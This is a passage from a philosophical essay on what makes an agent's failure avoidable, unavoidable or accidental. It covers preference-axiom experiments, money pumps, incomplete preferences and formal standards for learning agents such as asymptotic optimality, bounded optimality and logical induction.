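3. They saw any conflict between the rules they had selected and the lotteries they had chosen. They could change their lottery choices, give up the rule, do some of each, or leave the conflict alone.

To check that subjects were not just agreeing with whatever they read, the experimenters added a reversed version of each axiom. The reversed transitivity rule, for example, selects C over A after selecting A over B and B over C. Subjects selected the real axioms about 85% of the time and the reversed ones about 10% of the time. But those who had selected an axiom violated it about as often as those who had not. When subjects saw that their lottery choices conflicted with an axiom they had selected, they changed the choices in 47% of cases, gave up the axiom in 13%, and left the conflict as it was in just over a third.

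Nielsen and Rehbeck treat the 47% as mistakes by the subjects' own standards, which makes those choices irrational on Gilboa's test. But a smaller online experiment on the independence axiom gives some reason for caution. People who scored lower on a short test of reflective thinking were more likely to bring their choices into line with the axiom. One would expect the opposite if people revised their choices mainly because they grasped the argument. Some of the low scorers may simply have deferred to a rule they had already endorsed.

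Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the laboratory data and found a reliable effect for only two of the six axioms, transitivity and the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. For these two, subjects were more willing to revise choices that broke the real axiom than choices that broke its reversed version. The independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that if you choose an option from three, you also choose it when one of the other two is no longer available. There was no robust effect for the other four axioms, including independence and choosing lotteries that offer a better chance of every prize. A new online experiment with 451 people tested only the independence of irrelevant alternatives and confirmed the original pattern with smaller effects.

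Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not notice when they break the more complicated axioms, even when prompted. If so, many of the subjects who kept their choices were like the man who stared at the theorist, and we cannot yet tell them apart from people who understood the axiom and rejected it. The results may also depend on the method. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) contrasts Nielsen and Rehbeck, who first ask people to endorse abstract rules, with Humphrey and Kruse, who confront them more directly.

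These results do not fit well with Ahmed's definition. It lets people violate the two axioms they seem to care about after reflection, as the fruit-chooser does. Under uncertainty it requires something like the sure-thing principle, but experimenters have not shown that people reliably revise choices that break closely related axioms. This does not refute him, since nobody in these experiments saw a decision tree in which their choices defeated their purposes. But it means that "what people could be talked out of" depends on which argument they hear.

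### What "avoidable" depends on

Whether a failure was avoidable depends on which options we count the agent as having. Lewis defended people who take both boxes by denying that the million was available to them. The courier was at fault only if reading the notice was one of his options. With cyclic preferences, the dispute is over whether the agent could have had different preferences. Thoma reports an argument by Gustafsson in which the apartment hunter is offered all three apartments at once. Whichever she takes, she prefers another, so Gustafsson concludes that her preferences are irrational. Thoma replies that "never choose an option when you prefer another" is a sensible rule only for people who can follow it. The apartment hunter would have broken the rule whichever apartment she chose, so her failure was avoidable only if she could have changed her preferences.

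Whether the guest fails also depends on whether we judge her by her earlier or later preference. Before the party, she wants one glass of wine. With that glass in front of her, she would rather have two. She has two, so she gets what she wants by the later preference. She still fails on Ahmed's definition, which is based on what she would have chosen at the start from all the possible outcomes.

Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays raises the same issue. Ahmed describes a "pain pump" for him, given here with slightly different numbers. On Sunday the man expects 5 units of pain on Tuesday and 5 on Wednesday. On Monday he agrees to 3 more units on Tuesday in return for 1 fewer on Wednesday, because Tuesday is still in the future. He now faces 8 units on Tuesday and 4 on Wednesday. On Tuesday morning he cares about that day's pain like anyone else, so he accepts 2 more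 units on Wednesday to avoid 2.5 that day. He ends up with 5.5 units on Tuesday and 6 on Wednesday, which is more pain on both days than he faced at the start.

Ahmed does not think this shows that ignoring Tuesdays is irrational. The man has one choice function on Monday and another on Tuesday, and he loses only because of the combination. If he ignored Tuesdays even on Tuesdays, he would refuse the second exchange. Whether anyone has failed depends on whether we judge the man on Monday and the man on Tuesday together.

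Even when preferences stay the same, a single choice and a whole plan can be judged differently. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a "self-torturer" who, in Ahmed's version, may accept a tiny and irreversible increase in pain each week for 100 weeks, for $10,000 each time. He can never feel the difference from one week to the next, so each week he prefers to accept. If he always accepts, he ends up a millionaire in constant agony, which he would never have chosen from the full range of outcomes. On Ahmed's definition, he may keep all these preferences but must refuse at some point, though the definition does not determine when.

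Some philosophers would excuse the whole series. Gallow, in *Escaping the Cycle*, describes three boxes filled by a predictor who is right 80% of the time. If he expected you to take A, he left $100 in B and a bill for $100 in C. If he expected B, the money is in C and the bill in A, and if he expected C, the money is in A and the bill in B. When only two boxes are on offer, causal decision theory requires you to take B over A, C over B, and A over C, because the required box has an expected value $70 higher in each case. These verdicts seem to commit you to paying to have the boxes offered in a particular order, or paying to change a choice you have just made.

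Gallow accepts that a series of rational choices can lead to predictable ruin if you cannot commit yourself in advance. He calls this an "intrapersonal tragedy of the commons", by analogy with herders who each act sensibly but together ruin a shared pasture. On his view, none of your choices is irrational, and no single choice could have secured the better series. But someone who judges the series as a whole will say you could have avoided the loss by choosing differently.

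### A trader with no preference

Preferences are *incomplete* if an agent prefers neither of two options and isn't indifferent between them. Suppose the trader can keep her pitch in the market square or take a job on a fishing boat, and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, raising the rent on the pitch by £1 a week would make her prefer the boat, but it doesn't. She prefers the pitch at the old rent to the pitch at the new rent, but has no preference between the boat and the pitch at either rent.

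She gives up her pitch for the boat, and a week later gives up the boat for the pitch at the new rent. Neither swap goes against her preferences, yet she now pays £1 a week more for something she already had. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Gustafsson uses a case of this kind to argue that rational preferences must be complete. The argument assumes that if she prefers neither of two options, she may take either. It also assumes that what she may choose now depends only on what she can still get, so the options she has turned down are irrelevant.

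The philosopher Elliott Thornley thinks past choices can matter. In *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), he proposes that an agent with incomplete preferences should never choose an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. Under this rule, the trader can take the boat, but she will not then go back to the pitch at the higher rent. She avoids the loss and her preferences remain incomplete.

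Thornley argues against the claim, common among writers on artificial intelligence, that "coherence theorems" prove that any agent who does not maximise expected utility will choose dominated strategies. He points out that the cited theorems, such as Savage's, take completeness as an axiom and do not prove that an agent who violates it will lose anything.

Ahmed's definition also allows the trader's preferences. It cannot express Thornley's rule, because his choice functions ignore how the agent came to face a choice. In one of his examples, a passer-by can do nothing, lose her arms saving one child from a collapsing building, or lose her arms saving two. Many people think she may do nothing or save both, but may not save only one. Like the pitch at the higher rent, saving one child is clearly worse than one of the alternatives and not clearly worse than the other. On Ahmed's definition,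 a trader who knows that both offers are coming can keep her pitch, since accepting the boat might lead to the higher rent. This drops Gustafsson's assumption that she may always take either of two options when she has no preference between them.

So the verdict on the trader depends on the settings:

| How we judge her | Verdict on the higher rent |
|---|---|
| Each swap separately | No failure, because she never accepted anything she liked less than what she had |
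| Both swaps together, ignoring what she has turned down | A failure she could have avoided by refusing the boat, or by having complete preferences |
| Both swaps together, including what she has turned down | A failure she could have avoided by refusing the pitch at the higher rent |

John Wentworth and David Lorell replied in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to complete them, because they can gain by committing in advance. Suppose the trader cares about money and time outdoors, and prefers one option to another only if it gives her more of one good and no less of the other. A coin toss will decide whether she gets the pitch or the boat. If she gets the pitch, she can then trade 1 unit of money for 3 units of time outdoors. If she gets the boat, she can trade 1 unit of time outdoors for 3 units of money. She doesn't prefer making either trade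 to refusing it, so she may well refuse both. But if she commits before the toss to making whichever trade comes up, she gains 1 unit of each on average.

This is a strong argument for making the commitment, and an observer who saw her make both kinds of trade might conclude that she had a fixed exchange rate between money and time outdoors. But the argument works only if she can commit before the coin lands. Afterwards, either trade makes her better off in one way and worse off in another, and she can refuse it without going against her preferences. The dispute about completeness therefore depends partly on when the choice is judged, as the case of the wine did.

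### Desires instead of preferences

These arguments all measure failure by what the agent prefers or chooses among complete outcomes. Thoma thinks that such preferences cannot explain what is wrong with falling for a money pump. Suppose the apartment hunter's options are the three apartments and "apartment A, less $25". She prefers A less $25 to C, but prefers both A and B to it. Similarly, she prefers C to B, but prefers both A and A less $25 to C. If her preferences among outcomes are the only standard, paying $25 for nothing is no worse than ending up in apartment C, and nobody would call ending up in C a mistake.

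Thoma instead judges the agent's choices by her more basic desires, for things like space, a good view, a short commute and money. Apartment A with a $25 fee offers the same space, view and commute as apartment A without it, so she loses money and gains nothing by paying. Apartment C gives her more space than A but a worse view and a longer commute. This explains why paying the fee seems foolish and choosing C does not.

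By this standard, a preference can itself be a mistake. Thoma imagines someone who wants above all to eat healthily and therefore prefers the salad at her university's cafeteria. One day the salad is *Wurstsalat*, which is mostly sausage. If she still prefers it, her preference no longer serves her desire, and she fails by acting on it, although a standard based on her preferences would not count this as a failure.

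But basing rationality on desires weakens the case against cyclic preferences. The apartment hunter could avoid the fee by not acting on her preference for A over C when the agency asks for payment, or by temporarily changing that preference. Her desires give her no reason to avoid doing either, because they do not determine a single correct ranking of the apartments. Thoma concludes that the standard requirements of decision theory, including the ban on cyclic preferences, apply only to people who also want their choice dispositions to stay stable over time and across situations.

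Thoma's account seems to capture why people find money pumps alarming, but it requires a list of what the agent wants. If the apartment hunter enjoyed haggling with the agency, she would have got something she wanted for her $25.

### Whether the definition is absolute

Ahmed's definition comes closest to an absolute standard, because it takes the agent's ends entirely from her own choices. But it also depends on assumptions that her choices don't settle. It compares her results with what she would have picked at the start, judges whole sequences, and treats the options she has turned down as irrelevant. Gallow judges the steps separately, Thornley treats the past as relevant, and Thoma uses desires as the standard. All four can agree about every choice an agent makes and what she gets from it, and still disagree about whether she failed avoidably.

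Some failures count as avoidable on all these views. If the trader wants only money, and someone offers her both Dutch-book tickets as a single package for £1.20, she should refuse. But this is just the rule against dominated actions, which we can apply only once we have specified her ends and options. In harder cases the negative definition is no more absolute than the rules it was meant to replace, because we still have to choose the inputs when we decide what counts as "avoidable" and, to some extent, what counts as a "failure".

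## Unavoidable failure: what an agent cannot know or compute

The courier who could not finish his tide calculation in time had a good excuse for being late, because nothing he could have done would reliably have got him there by noon. An agent has this kind of excuse when she lacks a fact that she can learn only by taking the risk she wants to avoid, or when she has all the facts but too little time to work out what they imply. Computer scientists and philosophers have tried to say exactly how much these limits on knowledge and time excuse.

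### Two doors

An agent must open one of two doors, and whichever she opens will lock behind her. In one possible world, the left door leads to a reward of 0 at every later step and the right door to a reward of 1. In another possible world, the doors are swapped. Nothing she can see tells her which world she is in. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, takes the example from Hutter and uses it to show how large an agent's regret can get. Regret here is the total reward that the best policy for the actual world would collect over m steps, minus what the agent collects:

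| Policy | Regret if the right door is good | Regret if the left door is good |
|---|---|---|
| Open the left door | m | 0 |
| Open the right door | 0 | m |
| Toss a fair coin | m/2 on average | m/2 on average |

An agent who opens the left door with probability q has an expected regret over m steps of qm if the right door is good and (1 − q)m if the left door is good. These add up to m, so at least one is m/2 or more. Over 1,000 steps, every policy therefore has an expected regret of at least 500 in one of the two worlds.

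A gambler with k slot machines is much better off than the agent at the doors, even if she doesn't know which machine pays best, because she can always go back to one she has neglected. Good methods keep her regret over m pulls to roughly √(km), ignoring a constant factor. With four machines and 10,000 pulls, that is about 200, or 2% of the most she could have won, and the percentage keeps falling as she plays. The agent at the doors never gets a second try. One of the doors hides a *trap*, a situation that an agent can enter but not leave, and in which even the best policy earns less than the agent could have earned by staying out.

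If she opens the wrong door, her failure is unavoidable in the strict sense, because the facts had already determined the result and she could not have learned them before choosing. A prior that favoured one door would give her a reason to open it, but, like the trader, she would have difficulty justifying the prior. If there had been a reliable warning on the door, her failure would have been avoidable.

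### What asymptotic optimality promises

No policy can guarantee a small regret in every world, so theorists have looked for a weaker promise. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, proposed that an agent should eventually act as well as possible, whatever environment it is in. Let h be the history so far and V(π, h) the reward that policy π can expect from that point on, with later rewards discounted and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let V*(h) be the most that any policy could expect from the same history. A policy is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment,

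V*(h) − V(π, h) → 0

as time goes on. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal*, as Lattimore's BayesExp is, if the average of this gap over time goes to zero. The weak version permits infinitely many bad mistakes, as long as they take up a shrinking share of the agent's time.

Both versions of asymptotic optimality compare an agent's performance only with what it can still achieve, so an agent behind the bad door counts as optimal even if it read a reliable warning before opening the door. The standard therefore excuses some avoidable failures as well as unavoidable ones.

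In other ways asymptotic optimality is very demanding, because the agent can never be sure it has finished exploring. Suppose "up" always gives a reward of ½ and "down" gives none. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down", since each run would substantially reduce its value. A second environment could be identical until that time, but then give a reward of 1 for every further "down" after a long enough run. The agent never makes that run, because it sees exactly what it would have seen in the original environment, so its value stays at ½ or less when it could have been at least ¾.

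Lattimore and Hutter used this argument to prove that no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal, but as Leike points out, the proof covers only policies that never randomise. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents a randomising policy that is strongly asymptotically optimal, provided that the agent looks only a limited distance ahead. The more this agent expects to learn by exploring, the more likely it is to explore. A randomising agent can make exploration so unlikely at any given moment that it hardly reduces expected reward, and still explore infinitely often.

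Laurent Orseau proved that a Bayesian agent that only maximises expected reward eventually decides its current strategy is good enough and stops exploring, so it misses any better opportunity that opens up later.

### Why curiosity kills the agent

Endless exploration is dangerous in a world with traps. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that, with probability 1, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will make any given event either happen or become inaccessible. They assume that no sequence of actions makes the agent's value approach the maximum, because an agent assured of nearly perfect rewards forever could stop exploring.

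The argument has two steps:

1. The agent must try everything infinitely often. Take any recognisable situation that keeps recurring and any short plan that a computer could carry out. In some computable environment, carrying out that plan late enough unlocks rewards better than anything the agent has found. The agent cannot rule this environment out in advance, so it has to keep trying the plan.
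2. If the plan has some fixed chance of causing an event, repeating it without end makes the event certain. With a 1% chance each time, the probability of getting through 500 attempts is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 0.7%.

An agent avoids its own destruction only if, after some time, it never again has a recognisable opportunity with even a small fixed chance of destroying itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated. They compare it to a patient in a mental hospital, where the staff know that people can destroy themselves even with a pen. A chess program is not incapacitated just because it cannot destroy itself, but an agent acting in the real world would have to lose most of its abilities to be that safe.

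Leike had drawn a similar conclusion, in a formulation he credits to the philosopher Toby Ord: either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal. Any trap might contain hidden treasure, so an asymptotically optimal agent has to look inside all of them. By this standard, a cautious agent that stays out and misses a real treasure has failed, while a reckless agent that dies looking has not, although most people would judge them the other way round.

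Much research on learning agents avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Leike uses a related assumption called *recoverability*. If one agent always follows the best policy and another behaves as badly as possible for a while before switching to it, the first agent's advantage in a recoverable environment approaches zero as the switch comes later. Given this and some conditions on how the agent discounts the future, he proves that an agent whose expected gap goes to zero has regret that grows more slowly than time, so its average loss per step approaches zero, as the gambler's does.

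Cohen and colleagues think this kind of assumption may have misled the field. An algorithm usually does only slightly worse when the noise differs from the kind it was designed for, but one designed for a world without traps can fail catastrophically in a world that has them.

One alternative is an agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself but hands control to a mentor when it expects to learn enough from watching. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control goes to zero. In a simple simulation with a trap and a weak mentor, it did better than both the mentor and earlier asymptotically optimal agents. The guarantee of doing at least as well as the mentor is much more useful for survival, but it compares the agent only with its mentor. If a bad mentor would have opened the wrong door, Mentee may open it too without breaking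 the guarantee.

### Facts the agent could have worked out

The courier lacked time to calculate. Standard decision theory does not allow this excuse, because it assumes *logical omniscience*, meaning that agents know everything that follows from what they know. Suppose you can have 60p for certain, or £1 if the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π is 1 and nothing if it is 0. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, point out that the only recommendation under Bayesian decision theory is to calculate the digit. Nobody can do that, and if the digit is as unpredictable as a coin toss, the sensible choice is clearly the 60p.

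The laws of probability also don't allow an agent to give the digit a probability of one half. If the digit is 1, that is a mathematical truth, so it follows from any claim, including 1 + 1 = 2. A coherent agent can't be less sure of a claim than of something that implies it, so she must be as certain that the digit is 1 as she is that 1 + 1 = 2.

In 1955 the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon called for replacing this picture of rationality with one that fits the information and computing power that organisms actually have, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. His best-known proposal is *satisficing*, or taking the first option that is good enough. Someone who wants to find the best apartment would need an enormous amount of information, including the probability that apartment B will still be available if the landlord of apartment A turns her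 down. A satisficer sets a minimum standard and takes the first apartment that meets it.

Two calculations support Simon's view. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, the philosopher John Pollock imagined someone planning a week that involves 300 decisions with two options each. There are 2³⁰⁰ possible plans, or about 10⁹⁰, more than the estimated number of elementary particles in the universe. Christopher Cherniak made a similar point about checking beliefs for consistency. With 140 independent beliefs, there are 2¹⁴⁰ combinations of true and false, and a very fast computer would take 20 billion years to go through them.

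Satisficing is harder to defend as a complete standard of rationality. A buyer who considers any car with four wheels good enough will take the first one on the lot, and setting a better threshold may take as much work as finding the best car. Cherniak's standard has the same weakness. It requires an agent to remove some, but not all, of the inconsistencies that arise among her beliefs. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a person who removed a few only on Tuesdays would meet this standard. A standard that allows for limits needs a way to determine what an agent with those limits could have done.

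### Russell's four notions

The computer scientist Stuart Russell offered one in *Rationality and Intelligence* (1997), where he distinguished four things that "rational" could mean for an agent that has to compute its decisions:

- *Perfect rationality* is always doing what has the highest expected utility given one's information. A perfectly rational courier takes the ring road the moment he has the tide tables.
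- *Calculative rationality* is running a procedure that eventually finds the action that was best when it started. A courier who correctly works out the closure at half past twelve is calculatively rational, but his parcel is late.
- *Metalevel rationality* is choosing the best combination of thinking and acting, with the cost of thinking included. A courier of this kind would see that the calculation is not worth starting.
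- *Bounded optimality* is running the program that does best among all the programs one's hardware can run.

Russell preferred the last of these. In symbols, the boundedly optimal program is the program l that maximises

V(Agent(l, M), E, U)

where M is the machine, Agent(l, M) is the behaviour that results from running l on M, E is the range of environments the agent might face, and U is the utility function. V is the expected utility of that behaviour over the environments in E.

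Suppose a contestant has to solve puzzles against the clock. The prize shrinks by a tenth of its original value every minute, and her machine can run three programs, which think for one, two or three minutes and then answer:

| Minutes of thought | Probability of a correct answer | Prize remaining | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | **0.64** |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.7 | 0.595 |

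The two-minute program is boundedly optimal, although it gets one puzzle in five wrong. A third minute would have been enough to solve some of the puzzles it misses. These failures are still excusable, because none of the three programs can identify in advance which puzzles need the extra minute, and using it on every puzzle loses more than it gains.

The excuse depends on E containing many puzzles. If E contained only today's puzzle, and the machine could run any short program, the best program would print the right answer immediately, and every other program would have failed avoidably. If E contained only the actual world, the best program for the two doors would open the good door without any reason to prefer it. Bounded optimality makes sense as a standard only if E is varied enough that a program cannot succeed just by having the answer built in. Someone also has to choose a prior,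 which sets how much each environment counts towards the average.

### Deciding how long to decide

The contestant could see from the table that she should think for two minutes, but in real life she would have to work that out while the clock ran. Suppose it takes her 30 seconds. She then answers after two and a half minutes, and her expected value falls from 0.64 to 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6. That is still slightly better than the 0.595 she would get by always thinking for three minutes without planning. If the planning takes 40 seconds, her expected value is about 0.587, and she would have done better not to plan. But to find that out, she would have to compare planning with not planning, which also takes time. She would then have to work out whether that comparison was worth making, and so on.

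In 1967 Savage asked whether his theory could be improved by including the time and effort of thinking, or whether that would lead to paradox, "as I am inclined to believe but unable to demonstrate". In a 1991 paper, *How to Decide How to Decide How to…*, the economist Barton Lipman formally modelled the regress as a whole and looked for a point at which adding another level of questions changes nothing. Such a solution shows that the regress need not be contradictory, but a contestant with limited time could hardly work through it.

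Metalevel rationality leads to the regress, because the agent has to choose how much to think. A boundedly optimal agent doesn't make that choice. It runs a program that starts on the puzzle at once and stops after two minutes. This is the best program given the machine and the puzzles, but the agent doesn't need to know that.

But someone has to find the program. Oesterheld and colleagues describe Russell's approach as moving the decision problem from the agent to its designer, and they note that boundedly optimal agents are generally hard to design. The designer also has limited time and has to decide how much of it to spend searching. So bounded optimality avoids the regress as a definition of rational behaviour, but not as practical advice.

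This matters for the negative definition of rationality, which counts a failure as avoidable only if the agent could have recognised a better choice at the time. Perhaps a mathematician's brain could run a program that would solve many open problems in an afternoon. If so, she falls short of bounded optimality whenever she fails to solve one, even though nobody knows what the program is. Few people would call that failure avoidable. Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a more lenient version in 1995. Under it, a program qualifies if it would match the best program on all sufficiently hard problems when run on a machine faster by some constant factor. This is easier to achieve, but the factor could be so large that the program takes two years to do what the best program does in two minutes.

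### Beliefs that no efficient trader can exploit

One can also compare an agent with rivals whose computing power is also limited, rather than with the best possible program. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) does this for beliefs about mathematics and logic. It treats an agent's probabilities as prices. If she gives a claim a probability of 50%, anyone may buy or sell, for 50¢, a share that pays $1 if the claim is true. The trader in the market square was irrational if a bookmaker could sell her tickets that lost money whatever the weather. Everyone would fail that test in mathematics, since a bookmaker with unlimited time could calculate any digit of π and bet accordingly.

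*Logical induction* therefore restricts the bookmakers to trading strategies that a computer can carry out in *polynomial time*, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days so far. It requires that no such strategy make unlimited profits from the agent's prices over time without ever risking more than a fixed amount.

Suppose every day the agent sets a price of 15¢ on the claim that some very remote decimal digit of π is a 7. A trader can sell her one share, wait until somebody has calculated the digit, and then sell her another. He receives 15¢ each time and pays out $1 about one time in ten, so he gains 5¢ a share on average, and his total profit grows without limit. To stop him, the agent must move her price towards 10¢. A trader who knew the digits could still exploit her at 10¢, but if no polynomial-time strategy can predict them, she is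 excused for failing to predict them.

Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets this requirement. They prove that the beliefs of any agent who meets it become logically consistent in the limit, and that she learns to recognise patterns in mathematical truths, often long before she could verify them one by one. Where she can find no pattern, she learns the right frequency, such as the 10% for sevens.

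All of this holds only in the long run, and the known bounds on how long it takes are poor. An agent whose prices are nonsense for the first million days still meets the requirement if her later prices are good. The algorithm also makes no decisions, not even about what to think about next.

### Following the hypotheses that keep their promises

Oesterheld and colleagues extend the idea from beliefs to choices. Their agent faces one decision after another. Each time it chooses an option, estimates the reward and then receives the actual reward, which is between 0 and 1. It never learns what the other options would have paid. A *hypothesis* is a rule that recommends an option in each decision and promises a certain reward for taking it. The agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two conditions:

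1. *No overestimation.* In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
2. *Coverage.* If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have tested it by doing as it recommends. The total shortfall of the rewards below the promises in those tests must grow without limit. In other words, the agent can go on rejecting an attractive hypothesis only if it has a growing record of broken promises.

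The bet on π shows how the conditions work together. In each round, the agent can take either a known sum x or the value of a remote binary digit. The hypothesis "take x and expect x" always yields the expected reward, so the agent cannot reject it forever, and its estimates must eventually be at least x. The hypothesis "take the digit and expect 0.49" yields ½ on average, which is more than expected, so the agent's estimates must also rise to at least 0.49. The same holds for 0.499 and so on, up to ½. By the first condition, the agent's average reward must match its estimates. If it cannot predict the digits, it can do this only by taking x when x is above ½ and the digit when x is below ½, so it learns to take the 60p.

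One can build such an agent by holding an auction among the hypotheses before every choice. The winner decides what the agent does, pays the amount of reward it promised, and collects the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money, but every hypothesis receives a small allowance from time to time, so it can always bid again.

The main guarantee is that if an option can quickly be shown to pay at least a certain amount, the agent will earn at least that amount on average in the long run. The agent therefore learns to avoid schemes that would drain its money. It also learns to take only one box in Newcomb's problem, where that choice reliably pays more, so a causal decision theorist would not accept the guarantee as a neutral test of rationality.

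Because the agent judges hypotheses only by rewards it has received, it isn't blamed for missing a reward that no agent like it could get. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which one option pays ½ for certain, and the other pays 1 if the agent's own program would choose the certain ½ in this situation, and 0 otherwise. An agent that takes the ½ can calculate that the other option was set to pay 1, so its regret is ½ in every round. But it couldn't have collected the 1, because if its program had chosen the other option, that option would have paid 0. Agents that toss coins can keep their regret low in such cases, but the paper rejects the idea that rationality requires low regret, partly because keeping regret low can mean earning less.

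These guarantees also hold only in the limit and do not cover any particular choice. They require the agent to have somewhat more computing power than its rivals. Except in trivial cases, an agent that covers every hypothesis computable within some time limit cannot itself run within that limit. The agent must also keep testing hypotheses, which can be risky. If a hypothesis predicted a splendid reward for opening a dangerous door, the agent would have to try it until the evidence against the hypothesis was overwhelming, much as an asymptotically optimal agent would. The criterion counts only the reward from the current choice, not the effect a test might have on all the later ones.

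### A permitted rate of failure

One can also skip the question of why an agent fails and simply limit how often it may do so. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define an agent by a permitted failure rate δ and a maximum depth n, which is the number of subgoals it may have to achieve in sequence. For every goal up to that depth, the agent must satisfy

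P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible policy achieves it)

Their example is a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. Suppose the best possible policy succeeds 90% of the time and δ is 0.1. The robot must then succeed at least 81% of the time, so it may fail up to 19% of the time. Even the best policy would fail 10% of the time on average, and the other 9% is excused whether or not the robot could have avoided those failures.

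This definition applies to finite tasks as well as the long run. It does not require the agent to satisfy Savage's axioms or any other test of coherence. But it compares the agent with the best policy for the actual environment, so ignorance of that environment excuses failure only within the margin δ. At the two doors, an agent that chose wrongly would have no chance of success, while the best policy would be certain to succeed, so the agent would miss the bound for every δ below 1. Richens and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the agent can reach every state from every other.

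They also prove that an agent which meets the bound for goals of more than one step cannot be very ignorant. By watching which of two goals it pursues, one can work out how probable each result of each action is. If the true probability is P, the error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a result with a probability of 0.5, goals up to 101 steps deep and a δ of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075. Ignorance can excuse an agent this competent when it fails to predict rare events, where the error may be larger than the probability itself, but not when it fails to predict what usually happens.

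### What "unavoidable" is relative to

All of these standards compare the agent with something, and that comparison determines which of its failures count as unavoidable:

| Standard | What someone has to specify | What it excuses |
|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic optimality | A class of environments | Anything lost before the present, including by walking into a trap |
| Matching a mentor | The mentor | Anything the mentor would have done no better |
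| Bounded optimality | A machine, a range of environments and a utility function | Any failure of the best program for them |
| Logical induction | A class of trading strategies | Errors that no strategy in the class could exploit without limit |
| Bounded inductive rationality | A class of hypotheses | Missing rewards that no hypothesis in the class reliably delivers |
| Failure rate | δ, the depth n and an environment | Failures of the best policy, plus a fixed allowance |

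A faster machine is enough to change which of the contestant's failures are unavoidable. If the machine is twice as fast, the work that took two minutes takes one, and her expected value is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. The work that took three minutes takes a minute and a half, for an expected value of 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.7225, so the longer program is now slightly better. If she still stops at the point where her old machine would have stopped, she uses the same method and gives the same wrong answers to the same puzzles, but some of those failures are now avoidable.

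It is hard to say what a person's computational limits are. The psychologist George Miller estimated in 1956 that short-term memory holds about seven items, and later work suggests it may be closer to four. If rationality requires people to notice only the inconsistencies they can hold in mind together, then a discovery in psychology would change who counts as irrational. One can accept this, since it makes sense for a standard of human rationality to depend on what humans are like. But it also means that two agents with the same evidence, goals and behaviour can be judged differently because one has a better memory.

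### Is an excuse enough?

Many philosophers would object that an agent's limits excuse her choice without making it rational. Richard Feldman and Earl Conee argued in 1985 that "some standards are met only by going beyond normal human limits". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates their view with Belinda, whose son is on trial. The evidence shows that he is guilty, but she finds it so disturbing that she cannot assess it properly. Believing in his guilt is still the attitude her evidence supports, even if we sympathise with her. Feldman and Conee add that a teacher may set a standard for an A that most students cannot reach, and that no normal person can meet some standards of artistic excellence.

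The usual reply is that "ought" implies "can". If a ten-ton truck has pinned Abe to the ground and Beth is too weak to lift it, perhaps she ought to call for help or comfort him, but it makes no sense to say that she ought to lift the truck. By the same reasoning, nobody is required to calculate the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π before betting on it. The philosopher Paul Thagard held that principles of reasoning should not demand more than people are psychologically able to do.

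The examples of the teacher and the artist are weak objections to this reply, since some students do get an A and some artists are excellent. Belinda's case is stronger, but it concerns what she should believe, and the same may not hold for what people should do. Defenders of ideal standards can say that these standards are simple models that real agents approximate, like physics without friction. That comparison would be more convincing if there were an obvious ideal to approximate. Pollock argued that no definition of an optimal plan makes it reasonable to expect that any optimal plans exist. There might only be better and better planners, just as there is no fastest possible marathon runner.

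Even if "ought" implies "can", the principle establishes less than the negative definition needs. It shows that Beth did nothing wrong by leaving the truck where it was, but not that whatever she did instead was sensible. "Can" is also as unclear as "avoidable". Beth cannot lift the truck with her hands, but she might be able to if there is a jack in the boot of her car. Belinda cannot weigh the evidence today, but she might be able to in a year, or with a friend's help.

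Separating standards from advice resolves part of the dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the distinction with arithmetic, where the same axioms apply to children and adults but the two need different teaching. A six-year-old who says that 17 × 23 is 381 has made a mistake, even if nobody could have expected her to get it right, and the best advice for her may be to practise smaller numbers. Similarly, the contestant's answer can be wrong even if stopping after two minutes was the right thing to do. But unlike the answer to a multiplication, which is the same whoever calculates it, a perfectly rational choice depends on ends, a prior and a way of evaluating actions. Even somebody who makes no allowance for human limits has to choose these before calling the contestant's decision a mistake.

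## Accidental failure: luck, slips and noise

The courier made a slip when he turned into the wrong street. Slips and bad luck both count as accidental failures, but they are not equally good excuses. Economists, game theorists and psychologists have all defended the assumption that people are rational by explaining apparently irrational behaviour as slips.

### Luck in the world, slips in the agent

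Luck is variation in the world. If the bridge closes by chance one morning in ten, the courier can do the same thing every day and still sometimes be late. A slip is variation in the agent, who has the same plan every day but sometimes does something else.

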